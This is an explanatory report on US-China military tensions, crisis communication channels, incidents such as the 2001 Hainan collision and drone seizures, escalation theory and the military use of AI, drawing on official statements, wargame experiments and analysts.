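# US-China military relations, military AI and the risk of nuclear escalation

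## What are the United States and China preparing for, and how do their armed forces deal with each other?

The United States and China have the strongest armed forces in the western Pacific, and each trains and equips its forces for a possible war with the other. Both have nuclear weapons, and both are bringing artificial intelligence (AI) into their armed forces for tasks ranging from scheduling repairs to picking out targets. Yet their presidents met three times between May and November 2026, and their officers meet regularly to discuss how to avoid collisions at sea and in the air.

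### The disputes

Most of the places where US and Chinese forces could fight lie along the First Island Chain, a line of islands that runs from Japan through Taiwan and the Philippines towards the Malay Peninsula. *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China 2025* (2025), the Pentagon's annual report to Congress, describes the chain as the present focus of China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The Pentagon is the US Department of Defense, which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025.

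Taiwan sits in the middle of the chain. *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (2026), by Michael Swaine, an American analyst who has organised crisis simulations with Chinese participants, argues that Taiwan is the most likely cause of a full-scale war. China's government regards the self-governing island as its territory and has not ruled out taking it by force, according to DW (2026). The US government does not recognise Taiwan as an independent state, but it opposes any attempt to change the island's status by force and supplies it with weapons, according to Diário de Notícias' *China e EUA acordam reforçar comunicação militar para reduzir riscos de conflito*. Since 1980 no treaty has bound the United States to fight for Taiwan, so the president at the time would decide whether to enter such a war. The PLA plans as if the United States would fight. Pentagon officials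 report that it measures its concepts and equipment against the United States as the "strong enemy".

The same officials write that China expects to be able to fight and win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027. This is a rival's estimate of a readiness target, and it gives no date for an invasion. They list the PLA's options as an amphibious landing, a bombardment and possibly a naval blockade, and estimate that its strikes could reach up to 1,500 to 2,000 nautical miles, far enough to hit every US base in Japan. NOSI's *The Pentagon’s New China Report* (2025) describes a December 2025 exercise, "Justice Mission 2025", in which the PLA marked out sea and air exclusion zones around Taiwan for live fire. In the first half of November 2026, the PLA sent more than a hundred navy and coast guard vessels into the western Pacific without announcement. Analysts took this for a rehearsal of isolating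 Taiwan, according to Ryan's *Ukraine Diplomacy, Huge Russian Battlefield Losses and China’s Quiet Rehearsal*.

The PLA's readiness is debatable. Xi Jinping, China's leader, has purged many senior officers, and Nye and Sun (2026) suggest in *Strategic Stability and the Rebuilding of Xi's Military* that this may be an awkward time for Beijing to have its military tested. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, also noted the purges, but judged in its *Chapter 2 U.S. China Security and Foreign Affairs Year in Review* (2025) that the PLA had still improved its ability to attack Taiwan with little warning. Both assessments can be true, because a military can acquire ships and missiles quickly while losing the commanders who would have to use them together.

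China disputes reefs, fishing grounds and shipping lanes in the South China Sea with the Philippines, Vietnam and others. Pentagon officials accuse China's coast guard of "violent and aggressive tactics" there during 2024. That November, China declared new baselines, the lines from which a state measures its territorial waters, around Scarborough Shoal, a reef that the Philippines claims. The stakes look smaller than in Taiwan, but the American commitment is firmer because the United States has had a mutual defence treaty with the Philippines since 1951. A clash between two coast guards could therefore bring in the US Navy. So could a clash further north over the Senkaku Islands, which China claims and Japan, another treaty ally, administers.

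The third source of friction is the American military presence near China. US aircraft and ships gather intelligence off China's coast, outside its twelve-nautical-mile territorial waters. The US government holds that international law allows this. The Chinese government objects to surveillance within its exclusive economic zone, which extends 200 nautical miles from shore, and the PLA sends fighters and ships to meet the American forces. Chinese leaders also see American alliances as encircling China. According to the Pentagon, they were especially concerned in 2024 by American deployments of mid-range and anti-ship missiles to the Philippines and by arms sales to Taiwan. In May 2026, after talks with Xi in Beijing, President Donald Trump said that he had not decided on a major arms package for Taiwan, as reported in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump weighs Taiwan arms package after summit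 aimed at steadying US-China ties* (2026).

The missiles in the Philippines are an example of what political scientists call a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to be safer make another feel less safe, and the other responds in kind. This can happen even when nobody wants a war. The Philippine and US governments see the launchers as a way to discourage an attack, but Chinese planners see weapons that could sink their ships, so they have reason to build more ships and missiles of their own.

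### What each government says it wants

Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's under secretary for policy and a main author of its defence strategy, said at an event in Washington on 1 December 2026 that "we are not pursuing the strangulation of China", according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says*. He denied seeking regime change and said that the administration wanted "strategic stability" but did "insist on a favorable balance of power in the Indo-Pacific", which he called the most important market area in the world. In a statement to the Senate earlier in the year, Colby had said that the United States does not need to dominate the region, only to prevent anyone else from dominating it.

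These remarks follow the National Defense Strategy of January 2026, which Backer (2026) quotes at length in *Fleshing Out the America First Framework as Peace Through Strength Projections*. In a single passage, the strategy promises both more contact with the PLA and a "strong denial defense along the First Island Chain". Denial means having forces strong enough to make an attack fail, rather than forces that punish the attacker afterwards. *What Does the Trump Administration’s New National Defense Strategy Say About China?* (2026), by Bonny Lin and Brian Hart, China specialists at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes how much the wording had softened. The strategy never mentions Taiwan directly and no longer labels China a strategic competitor, and US officials had previously given such reassurances only in private. But Lin and Hart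 also observe that defending the whole chain covers the Senkakus, the South China Sea and the Taiwan Strait. A Chinese scholar they quote similarly concluded that the rhetoric was softer but that there was no sign the United States had relaxed its efforts at containment.

Much of the disagreement is about what the word "favorable" implies. Swaine takes it to mean containing China through superior military power, whereas a stable balance would only let each side block the other's attack. Colby would presumably answer that a military advantage is needed to keep China from dominating its neighbours. But a Chinese general cannot tell from the number or position of the forces which of these purposes they serve.

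China's preferred phrase for the relationship is a "constructive China-US relationship of strategic stability". Xi explained it to Trump in Beijing on 14 May 2026. *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists its four parts: cooperation as the mainstay, competition "within proper limits", manageable differences, and an "expectable peace". Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on constructive strategic stability* (2026) reports that the two presidents agreed in September to base this relationship on "respect, fairness and reciprocity". Xi also warned in May that the two governments would have "clashes and even conflicts" if they mishandled Taiwan.

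Both governments use the term "strategic stability", but it can mean different things. In the narrow sense used in nuclear theory, it means that neither side can gain by striking first, so neither feels pressed to do so in a crisis. Xi uses it to describe the whole political relationship, including Taiwan, so an American arms sale to the island could breach it without affecting the nuclear balance. As Swaine complains, neither government has publicly set out a sequence linking political assurances to military restraint that the other could verify. After the meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, they promised an action plan but published neither its contents nor a timetable. According to the Chinese account, Trump repeated the old American formula that the United States "does not support" Taiwanese independence. Beijing has wanted the stronger word "opposes". The White House had not released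 its own account when Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* appeared.

### Who commands and who talks

The PLA answers to the Chinese Communist Party through the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs. Under the commission, five theatre commands each direct the land, sea and air forces in one part of the country and beyond. The Eastern Theater Command is responsible for the Taiwan Strait and the East China Sea, and the Southern Theater Command for the South China Sea. In the United States, orders run from the president through the secretary of war to Admiral Samuel Paparo, the head of Indo-Pacific Command, which is based in Hawaii. He commands US forces across the whole region, so he has more than one Chinese counterpart.

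The American defence secretary is in the chain of command, while the Chinese defence minister mainly conducts military diplomacy and commands no troops. Routine contact with foreigners goes through the Central Military Commission's Office for International Military Cooperation. An American officer who wants to reach the commander of a Chinese fleet therefore has to go through people who do not command that fleet.

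The oldest of the regular talks began in January 1998, when the two defence chiefs signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA). UDN's *與川習會同時 美中舉行海上軍事安全磋商* (2026) calls it the first confidence-building measure between the two militaries, meaning a voluntary step that reduces misreading without limiting weapons. Under the agreement, officers meet in working groups, and once a year at general's level, to review encounters between their ships and aircraft against agreed rules of behaviour, weeks or months after the event. The Defense Policy Coordination Talks deal with policy. According to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *Readout of September 2024 U.S.-PRC Defense Policy Coordination Talks* (2024), the American side raised the Philippines, North Korea, Taiwan and China's support for Russian arms makers during the two-day meeting. A separate Crisis Communication and Prevention Working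 Group discusses how to talk when something has gone wrong. At its first session, held by video in October 2020, both delegations agreed that they needed mechanisms for timely communication during a crisis, according to Defense-Aerospace (2020). In November 2026, they discussed additional channels for the same purpose. Diário de Notícias called the 2026 session the group's first, but Pentagon officials had already recorded a second one in October 2024.

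The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* lists the leaders' 2026 meetings, which are the highest level of these contacts.

| Channel | Who takes part, and for what | Example | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' meetings | The presidents, to set the political direction | Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen in 2026; Miami expected in December | The Straits Times |
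| Defence ministers | The US secretary and the Chinese minister, for senior political contact | Pete Hegseth and Dong Jun, Malaysia, October 2025 | Diário de Notícias |
| Defense Policy Coordination Talks | A Pentagon deputy assistant secretary and a PLA general from the cooperation office, on policy | 18th round, Beijing, September 2024 | U.S. Indo-Pacific Command |
| MMCA | Naval, air and coast guard officers, on the safety of encounters | Hawaii in May and Shanghai in November 2026 | UDN |
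| Theatre commanders | The head of Indo-Pacific Command and a PLA theatre commander, on operations | Paparo and General Yang Zhibin of the Eastern Theater, Canada, September 2026 | The Korea Times |
| Defence telephone link | Senior officials or commanders, by voice or video | Paparo and the Southern Theater commander, September 2024 | Department of War |
| Crisis working group | Pentagon and PLA officials, on communication in a crisis | Washington, November 2026 | The Korea Times |

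Most of these contacts are scheduled meetings. In the first hour after a collision, only a call would be fast enough, and the other side would have to be willing to answer. China has suspended contacts before, notably in August 2022 in protest at a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives.

### The nuclear vocabulary

A nuclear-armed state deters attack mainly through its second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. Counterforce attacks, which target the other side's nuclear weapons instead of its cities, threaten that ability. Suppose a state has 100 missiles, a surprise attack destroys 90 of them, and missile defences stop half of the rest. The five that get through might be enough to deter any sane attacker, but the state's leaders may not want to rely on that. They can build more missiles,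 hide them better, or plan to fire before the attack lands.

Launch on warning means firing back before an incoming attack lands. The Pentagon calls China's version "early warning counterstrike" and describes it as "similar to launch on warning" (quoted in California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China’s Military*). Erickson (2025), summarising the Pentagon's findings, gives 90 seconds for detecting an intercontinental missile and three to four minutes for the alert. Such a missile takes about half an hour to travel between the two countries, so a decision to retaliate has to be made in the time remaining after the alert.

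China has promised since its first nuclear test in 1964 never to be the first to use nuclear weapons, a policy known as no first use. The United States has made no such promise. Launch on warning, which means firing before an incoming missile lands, could break China's pledge, because a state that retaliates against a false alarm has struck first. Whether a false alarm leads to a launch depends on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3): the sensors, networks, people and procedures through which a government orders, releases or holds back its nuclear weapons.

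### How a conflict grows

Escalation is accidental when a malfunction, collision or unauthorised act enlarges a conflict without any government choosing to escalate. For example, a drone could lose its radio link during a standoff and hit a destroyer.

Inadvertent escalation starts when one side acts deliberately and the other sees the act as more threatening than intended. Swaine describes an example from a closed-door simulation in the 2010s, part of a project funded by the US military. The American team moved an aircraft carrier away from a dispute between China and the Philippines to reassure the Chinese team. The Chinese team was alarmed, because the carrier now seemed ideally placed to launch attacks while being harder to hit. The example shows that a careful move can be misread, but it is a single exercise recounted by its organiser, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens.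 A real war would create opportunities for worse misreadings. For example, if one side attacked a radar used for both ordinary air defence and nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the other could mistake the attack for the start of a nuclear strike.

In deliberate escalation, a government knowingly intensifies a conflict because it expects to gain or fears losing. A state losing a naval battle might fire a single nuclear weapon at sea to frighten its opponent into stopping. American planners take this possibility seriously and want ways to respond short of all-out war. According to Perry World House (2026), a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, Colby spoke in August 2026 of "rationally employable, limited options" for managing escalation.

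### What counts as military AI

Military AI ranges from logistics software to autonomous weapons. Logistics software can predict when an engine will fail or where fuel will run short. Target-recognition programs identify ships or vehicles in images. Decision-support systems sort information or recommend actions, while a person formally decides. An autonomous weapon, once someone has switched it on, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Many drones are not autonomous weapons, because a pilot steers them remotely.

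Official terms add to the confusion. The PLA uses "intelligentized warfare" to mean war in which AI shapes sensing, decisions and weapons. The Trump administration says "super intelligence" (SI) for artificial intelligence in general, including ordinary systems. Both governments speak of human control, the principle that people, not machines, make a given military decision, but they have published no shared definition.

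Perry World House argues that AI's military effect depends more on the organisations that adopt it than on the capabilities of any single model, and that armed forces adopt new tools slowly. If so, decision-support systems deserve at least as much attention as weapons. When a program sifts two hundred radar tracks and shows an officer the five it rates most dangerous, the officer still decides how to respond, but considers only those five tracks.

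## How often do the two forces come close to an accident, and do uncrewed systems make one more likely?

In a routine interception of a US reconnaissance aircraft, the Chinese fighter pilot identifies the aircraft, keeps a safe distance and follows it until it leaves. The published US figures include only dangerous interceptions, so they do not show what share of all interceptions are dangerous.

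### Counting the near misses

In October 2023 Ely Ratner, then the Pentagon's assistant secretary for the Indo-Pacific, said that PLA pilots had carried out more than 180 "coercive and risky" intercepts of US aircraft since the autumn of 2021. That is about one every four days, and more than in the previous decade. With cases against allies and partners included, the total was nearly 300, according to the 315th Airlift Wing, a US Air Force unit that published his remarks.

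Ratner described pilots who flew recklessly, came too close or too fast, or released flares and chaff, the metal strips that confuse radar. The U.S. Department of Defense's *2023 CMPR Fact Sheet* (2023) adds shining lasers. It also lists Chinese missiles flying over Taiwan under "coercive and risky" activity, so that phrase covers more than intercepts. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the Pentagon keeps its exact criteria for a risky intercept secret, so outsiders cannot check how much of the increase came from worse flying and how much, if any, from stricter counting. According to ASPI's *China's air and maritime coercion*, a tracker run by an Australian think tank, the Pentagon released photographs and videos with details of 15 incidents, which makes it possible to check some individual cases.

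The U.S. Department of Defense wrote in its 2024 report on China that the PLA had made fewer such intercepts since late 2023. In April 2024 a senior American officer also described less unsafe behaviour at sea and in the air "over the last several months", as Clark reported in *U.S., Chinese military officials resume talks on operational safety*. The fall roughly coincided with a summit in November 2023, at which Xi Jinping agreed to resume the military talks that China had broken off.

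This timing supports an argument about earlier incidents from the Institute for National Strategic Studies, a research centre at the Pentagon's National Defense University. Its analysts blamed China's motives more than any shortage of rules. They argued that China harasses surveillance missions to make them more burdensome and riskier, hoping the United States will fly fewer of them. If Chinese commanders could cut the number of dangerous intercepts within months, much of the danger came from policy, and they could bring it back just as quickly.

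The number of encounters may not have fallen along with the number of dangerous intercepts. *Tracking China's Increased Military Activities in the Indo-Pacific in 2025* (Lin, Hart and colleagues, 2026) found more Chinese activity that year in the Taiwan Strait, in the South China Sea, near Japan and beyond the First Island Chain. The Department of War expects US and Chinese forces to operate near each other increasingly often. In April 2024, American officials welcomed China's safer behaviour towards US forces but said it was still acting "very dangerously" against Philippine vessels.

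After the two militaries met in Hawaii in May 2026, the Chinese side repeated its objection to the American missions themselves, including "close-in reconnaissance and harassment" and the use of freedom of navigation as a pretext, according to Anadolu (2026). That month China Daily reported a Chinese think tank's finding that nearly 200 warships from 18 countries outside the region had operated in the South China Sea in 2025. The Pentagon counts unsafe flying by Chinese pilots, whereas the think tank counted warships from outside the region simply for being present. Chinese pilots could therefore meet the American complaint by flying more carefully, but China would still object unless there were fewer patrols.

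### The collision near Hainan in 2001

On 1 April 2001, a Chinese pilot died in one of these interceptions. A US Navy EP-3, a slow, propeller-driven surveillance aircraft with 24 people aboard, had flown from Okinawa in Japan to listen to Chinese communications. Two F-8 fighters from the island of Hainan met it over international waters. Kraska and Pedrozo's *The US-China Arrangement for Air-to-Air Encounters Weakens International Law* puts the encounter more than 75 miles from the island.

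At 9:07 a.m., by the Chinese government's timing, a fighter flown by Wang Wei hit the EP-3 and broke apart. Search teams never found Wang. The American aircraft lost its nose cone, rolled over and fell more than 2,000 metres before its pilot, Shane Osborn, regained control. Before landing, the crew sent distress calls, heard no reply and began destroying secret equipment and data. Osborn landed at Lingshui, a military airfield on Hainan, at 9:33, and Chinese soldiers took the crew into custody. The Chinese government said the EP-3 had swerved into the fighter and then landed without permission. Osborn said he had been flying straight and level on autopilot when Wang came too close.

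American officials in Beijing and Hawaii spent much of the day trying to reach Chinese counterparts. Joseph Prueher, the US ambassador and a former commander of American forces in the Pacific, did not meet an assistant foreign minister until that evening, about twelve hours after the collision. American diplomats first saw the crew late on 3 April. Doshi (2020), an American China specialist, counts the episode among several crises in which the two governments hardly used their crisis communication mechanisms.

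Diplomats settled the matter with a letter dated 11 April, in which Prueher wrote that the United States was "very sorry" for Wang Wei's death and for the EP-3's landing without verbal clearance. The Chinese government could present this to its public as an apology, and the American government could deny that it was one. The crew flew home the next day. American surveillance flights resumed in May, and China returned the aircraft in pieces in July.

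Nobody had fired a shot, and by the time officials in Washington understood what had happened, the American crew was alive on the ground. The crew's captivity humiliated the United States, but it also made bargaining more attractive than force and gave China something to trade. No wider military crisis was under way that might have led either side to mistake the collision for the start of an attack. China was also within months of joining the World Trade Organization and had reason to protect its relations with the United States.

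Much of this was luck. If Osborn had failed to regain control, 24 Americans would have died, with no survivor to describe the collision, and President George W. Bush would have faced demands for a stronger response than a carefully worded letter. The two governments could argue for eleven days because nothing was forcing them to act sooner.

### What the encounter rules require

In November 2014 the US and Chinese defence ministries signed the U.S. Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Rules of Behavior* (2014), which set out how their warships and military aircraft should behave when they meet. It builds on the international collision regulations and on the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, which the navies of the western Pacific adopted the same year. Commanders should avoid shining lasers at the other side's personnel or lights at a ship's bridge, and neither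 side may board or salvage the other's military vessels or aircraft without consent. A September 2015 supplement added rules for encounters between aircraft.

These rules leave commanders a lot of discretion. The memorandum is not legally binding, and the parties are to follow the air rules "to the extent practicable when compatible with mission requirements", as The Diplomat's *US-China Military Agreements Dodge Deep Differences* (2015) points out. A pilot ordered to drive away a surveillance aircraft can argue that keeping well clear of it is incompatible with the mission. Kraska and Pedrozo object that the annex encourages pilots to talk to each other but then states that they are not obliged to. It also lets each air force judge safe separation by its own national rules. They consider the text weaker than existing law, because it says that the two sides "should" act consistently with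 the convention on civil aviation, which already obliges them to fly with due regard for others.

The surge in dangerous intercepts came six or more years after the two sides signed the air rules. Doshi concludes that such agreements do not reduce dangerous behaviour. Nobody can say how many intercepts there would have been without the rules, and at their May 2026 talks the two militaries still reviewed how they carry them out. But rules written to prevent accidents have little effect on a pilot ordered to make the other crew nervous.

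The memorandum does not cover coast guards. Barack Obama and Xi committed in 2015 to similar rules for them, according to *The Siren's Song of Coast Guard Behavioral Norms in the Western Pacific*, but the promised rules did not appear. Hu (2021), who directs a maritime research centre at Peking University, argues against extending the rules in *Why Are the China-US Military Rules of Encounters Inapplicable to Coast Guards?*. He argues that China's coast guard rarely has dangerous encounters with American warships, and that a coast guard enforces the law, which can involve confrontation that a navy would avoid in peacetime. He also suspects that the American proposal is meant to make it easier for the US to intervene in China's disputes with its neighbours.

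Hu may be right about American warships, but the greater danger is between Chinese ships and those of the Philippines, a US treaty ally. In December 2024 a Chinese coast guard ship fired water cannon at a Philippine vessel, and Chinese crews sideswiped others, according to the Department of War. In August 2025 a Chinese destroyer and a Chinese coast guard cutter collided while chasing a Philippine patrol ship near Scarborough Shoal. If the destroyer had hit the Philippine ship instead, the American government would have had to decide within hours whether its treaty applied.

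The rules also poorly cover uncrewed systems, meaning aircraft, boats and submersibles with nobody aboard. The law of the sea defines a warship as having a crew, which excludes naval drone boats. War on the Rocks' *Uncrewed but Confident*, by Thomas Shugart, a retired US submarine officer, lists the resulting gaps. The 2014 rules give no guidance about blinding a drone's sensors or jamming its control link, and a drone might not carry a radio for the frequencies the rules expect ships to use. The 2015 rules for aircraft are ambiguous about how a drone should avoid a collision.

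### Machines as targets

On 15 December 2016 the crew of the USNS Bowditch, an American survey ship, were recovering two underwater gliders about 50 nautical miles off Subic Bay in the Philippines. The gliders were small, slow submersibles that measured the temperature and salinity of the water. Sailors from a Chinese navy ship that had been following the Bowditch put out a small boat, took one of the gliders and left, despite American demands by radio to return it. China's defence ministry said the sailors had removed an unidentified object to protect shipping. China returned the glider five days later.

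It is hard to imagine Chinese sailors taking an American boat with two people in it on similar grounds. In the South China Morning Post article *China and US 'need rules' for underwater drone clashes*, Yan Yan, a maritime lawyer at a Chinese government think tank, said the multinational code for encounters at sea could not yet apply to underwater drones, though the parties could add an appendix to cover them.

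Other governments have gone further than seizing uncrewed craft. In March 2023 Russian pilots dumped fuel on an American surveillance drone over the Black Sea, then a Russian fighter struck it, and the drone was lost. Shugart writes that this behaviour would have violated the Soviet-era agreement on incidents at sea if the aircraft had carried a crew. In February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had drifted across the United States. The Chinese government protested that it was a civilian airship blown off course, but took no military action in response.

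In these cases the loss of a machine did not lead to fighting. But someone was willing to take or destroy it, perhaps because they expected that fighting would not follow. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, warns that armed drones can make it politically easier for a government to use force because it thinks it is running less risk.

An uncrewed system may also do something its owner did not intend. An officer who sees a crewed aircraft turn towards his ship can call the pilot, who can explain or turn away. A drone that has lost its control link may follow a stored route home or circle, and the officer cannot tell whether it is malfunctioning or following orders. Shugart proposes an agreed signal for a machine that is no longer under its owner's control. This danger is so far mostly theoretical for the two forces in the Pacific, whereas deliberate interference with drones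 has already happened.

### What officers did when they lost a drone

The best evidence on whether drone losses escalate a crisis comes from experiments. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) randomly divided 28 people with American military experience into seven teams of three to five. Each team played the planning staff of a US air operations centre and had 30 minutes to recommend a response to a shootdown. In the scenario, Katunia, a fictional country in a territorial dispute with an American ally, had shot down an unarmed US reconnaissance aircraft with a missile in the ally's airspace, and the wreckage had fallen inside Katunia.

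Lin-Greenberg varied only the aircraft between teams. Four teams lost a Predator drone, while the other three lost a crewed MC-12 and the four people in it.

| | Drone lost (4 teams) | Crewed aircraft lost (3 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended military strikes | 0 | 3 |
| Recommended a military recovery operation | 1, and only "if easy" | 2 |
| Relied on diplomacy or shows of force | 4 | 0 |

If three of the seven teams would have struck regardless of the type of aircraft, a random division would have put all three in the crewed group only one time in 35. Because seven teams are very few, Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 US military officers, giving them a similar scenario and five possible responses, ranging from no action to a limited air strike. On average, they chose milder responses when the aircraft was a drone than when it was crewed, even if the crewed aircraft's pilot had survived.

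The teams' conversations help to explain the difference. Players who had lost a drone joked about it, and one team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator." Still, anger seems to have mattered less than calculation, since most of the talk in both groups was about preventing the next attack. The teams that lost drones also worried about looking weak, and one threatened to use force if it lost another. Lin-Greenberg accepts that repeated losses could provoke a stronger response.

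Real cases mostly fit the same pattern, but less clearly. Russia ignored the loss of a drone that Turkey shot down in October 2015. When Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet a month later, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria. In 2019, Iran shot down an American drone that had cost $130 million, and the United States responded with a cyberattack. Donald Trump said that a person aboard would have made "a big, big difference". Yet he also said that he had approved air strikes and cancelled them ten minutes beforehand, so the loss of a drone nearly led to an attack. Killing a crew does not always bring retaliation either. North Korea shot down a US reconnaissance aircraft in 1969, killing 31 Americans, and Richard Nixon sent a large force to the area but did not attack. The players in the game were military planners advising a commander, and presidents can be more cautious than their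 planners.

The players were also all American. A Chinese staff might see a lost drone differently, particularly if it went down near Taiwan.

The experiment begins after the shootdown, so it cannot show whether drones make shootdowns more common. In another war game, Lin-Greenberg found that players who expect no retaliation may be more willing to shoot down a rival's drones. In a later talk, summarised in Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*, he argued that drones make confrontations more frequent but generally less intense.

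Whether replacing crewed aircraft with drones is safer depends on how many more incidents it would cause and how much less likely each would be to lead to fighting. Nobody has measured either for the United States and China. Suppose that one in 50 incidents with crewed aircraft leads to fighting, against one in 250 with drones. Switching to drones would then reduce the danger even if incidents tripled, but increase it if they rose tenfold. For a surveillance flight that either kind of aircraft could make, the existing evidence suggests that a drone is safer. There is much less evidence about the extra flights that governments would order only because no pilot was at risk.

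### Do accidents start wars?

Even the crewed incidents have not led to war, and some political scientists doubt that wars start this way at all. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), Dan Reiter studied a related question: how often wars begin because one side fears that the other is about to attack. Of 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980, he found only three that began mainly from such fear: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea in 1950 and the Six-Day War of 1967. Many theorists had held that this fear could turn a small incident during a tense peace into war, but Reiter concluded that leaders usually hold back because they dread the political consequences of being the aggressor.

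This is good evidence against assuming that every near miss almost led to war. But Reiter counted wars of pre-emption, not wars that grew out of accidents. An accident could also lead to war through public anger or a series of reprisals, even if neither side expected an imminent attack. Shugart, who worries about these incidents, concedes that accidental and inadvertent escalation is "somewhat rare" in the historical record.

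He argues that the United States and China run a higher risk than history suggests. They would probably disagree about who had caused an incident, because China treats much of the sea and air in question as its own. They have not used military links to defuse crises, as the United States and the Soviet Union did. In naval warfare with missiles, the side that attacks effectively first tends to win, so a commander who believes that a battle has begun has good reason not to wait. The historical list offers some support, since one of Reiter's three cases is a war between China and the United States, fought before China had nuclear weapons.

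A small chance of accidental war matters more when the war could be nuclear. If the yearly chance of an accident growing into a nuclear war were one in a thousand, the chance over 40 years would be about 4 percent. No one knows the true figure, and it cannot be estimated from a record of 67 mostly non-nuclear wars. Someone who accepts all of Reiter's findings could still think that a risk of this size justifies considerable effort to reduce it.

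The sceptics can reply that nuclear weapons also make leaders more careful. PLA doctrine stresses "effective control" of a crisis, which includes avoiding an unintended war. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, Soviet officers shot down an American aircraft over Cuba without permission from Moscow, and John F. Kennedy did not retaliate. But he also said that the United States should destroy the missile sites if more aircraft came under fire, so his restraint does not show that he would have held back after a second shootdown.

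The sceptics are probably right about a collision on an ordinary day, like the one in 2001. The danger is greater when forces are already preparing to fight. If the same collision happened during a Chinese exercise around Taiwan, with live-fire zones in place and missile crews on alert, commanders on both sides might have only minutes to decide whether it was an accident. After the 2001 collision, it took twelve hours for the two sides to have their first proper conversation.

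## Why have the military channels failed when they were needed?

After the 2001 collision, American officials spent half a day looking for someone to talk to. To shorten such waits, the two governments agreed in 2008 to set up a telephone link between the Pentagon and China's defence ministry, and in 2015 they signed rules for using it to notify each other of a military crisis. Yet in August 2022 and February 2023, Chinese defence officials would not talk when their American counterparts asked to.

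### Suspension and repair

China broke off military contacts after American arms sales to Taiwan in 2008 and 2010, and again after Nancy Pelosi visited the island in August 2022. On 5 August, with PLA live-fire exercises under way around Taiwan, China's foreign ministry cancelled three sets of military talks: those between theatre commanders, the annual policy talks, and the maritime safety talks under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA). It also suspended cooperation on climate change, drugs and cross-border crime.

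The ministry's list did not mention the telephone hotline, although UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* reports that Beijing suspended it too. Whether it was suspended made little difference that week because, according to American press reports, senior Chinese officers did not return calls from Lloyd Austin, then the defence secretary, or General Mark Milley, then the most senior US officer. The refusals had begun before Pelosi's visit. In May 2023 Pentagon officials said that China had declined or ignored more than a dozen requests for contact between senior leaders since 2021.

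Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to restore the talks when they met in California in November 2023. The cancelled contacts resumed one at a time.

| Contact cancelled in August 2022 | First held again | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Policy talks | January 2024 | 17 months |
| Maritime safety talks | April 2024 | 20 months |
| Talks between theatre commanders | September 2024, by video | 25 months |

The officials who discuss policy were talking again eight months before the commanders who would have to manage a clash.

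On 17 July 2024 China's foreign ministry also halted talks on arms control and non-proliferation, again blaming American arms sales to Taiwan. Diplomats ran these talks and had held only one round, in November 2023. The military talks continued, but in November 2024 Dong Jun, China's defence minister, declined to meet Austin at a regional conference in Laos. *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks* (Robertson, 2024) described the refusal as the first breakdown in a year.

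### The balloon

On 28 January 2023 a Chinese balloon about 200 feet tall entered American airspace over Alaska. It drifted across Canada and then the continental United States, passing near a nuclear missile base in Montana. The State Department raised the matter with the Chinese embassy on 1 February, and two days later Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, postponed a trip to Beijing. On 4 February an American fighter shot the balloon down off South Carolina.

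The Pentagon immediately asked for a secure call between Austin and Wei Fenghe, then China's defence minister. China refused. Five days after the shootdown, a defence ministry spokesman said that the United States, by attacking the airship, had failed to create the right atmosphere for talks between the two militaries. The ministry had received the request and turned it down, although people often describe the episode as an unanswered call, which suggests neglect or a technical fault.

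This refusal is weaker evidence than it first appears of how Beijing would act in a dangerous crisis. The Pentagon asked for the call after the balloon had come down, when nobody's life was at risk and neither military was preparing to fight. Diplomats were still in contact. Beijing risked little by refusing, but it would risk more if two warships had just exchanged fire.

The military channel worked better in an earlier case. In October 2020 American intelligence suggested that Chinese leaders feared a US attack before the presidential election. Milley called General Li Zuocheng, his Chinese counterpart, on 30 October and told him that no attack was coming. He called again on 8 January 2021, two days after rioters stormed the US Capitol, to say that the American government was stable. Li took both calls, as Milley later confirmed to the Senate.

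So Chinese officers have talked when their own leaders were worried and wanted information, and have refused when the Americans asked for an explanation. Two cases cannot establish a rule, but if they are typical, Chinese officers would be more likely to answer a call in a crisis that frightened both governments than the record of 2022 and 2023 suggests. They would be less likely to answer if Beijing felt wronged and confident and only Washington was worried.

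### Guardrails

Biden's officials often called military channels "guardrails" that would keep the two countries' continuing competition from turning into a war. Donald Trump's officials use the word less but make much the same case. The U.S. Department of Defense has called the exchanges "a credible channel for crisis prevention" and wants them to endure "regardless of broader strategic dynamics". On this view, an arms sale to Taiwan is no reason to cancel a meeting about collisions, because a collision would be most dangerous while the two governments were quarrelling over the sale.

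Chinese officials reply that guardrails do not address the underlying cause. In March 2023 Qin Gang, then foreign minister, said that if the United States kept speeding down the wrong path, no number of guardrails would prevent a crash. That June, a Chinese destroyer cut across the bow of an American one in the Taiwan Strait. Shortly afterwards, at a conference in Singapore, Li Shangfu, who had replaced Wei as defence minister, asked why the dangerous encounters all happened near China and not near other countries. He said that foreign warships and aircraft should stay away to avoid them.

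Chinese officials have kept this view during the recent thaw. At a reception in Washington in July 2026, Xie Feng, China's ambassador, welcomed the better relations but named four "red lines" that the United States should not challenge: Taiwan, democracy and human rights, China's political system, and its right to development. Robson's report on the event for the US military newspaper Stars and Stripes also quoted Alvaro Smith, the Pentagon official responsible for China, as saying that communication between the two militaries was "stronger than it has been in years".

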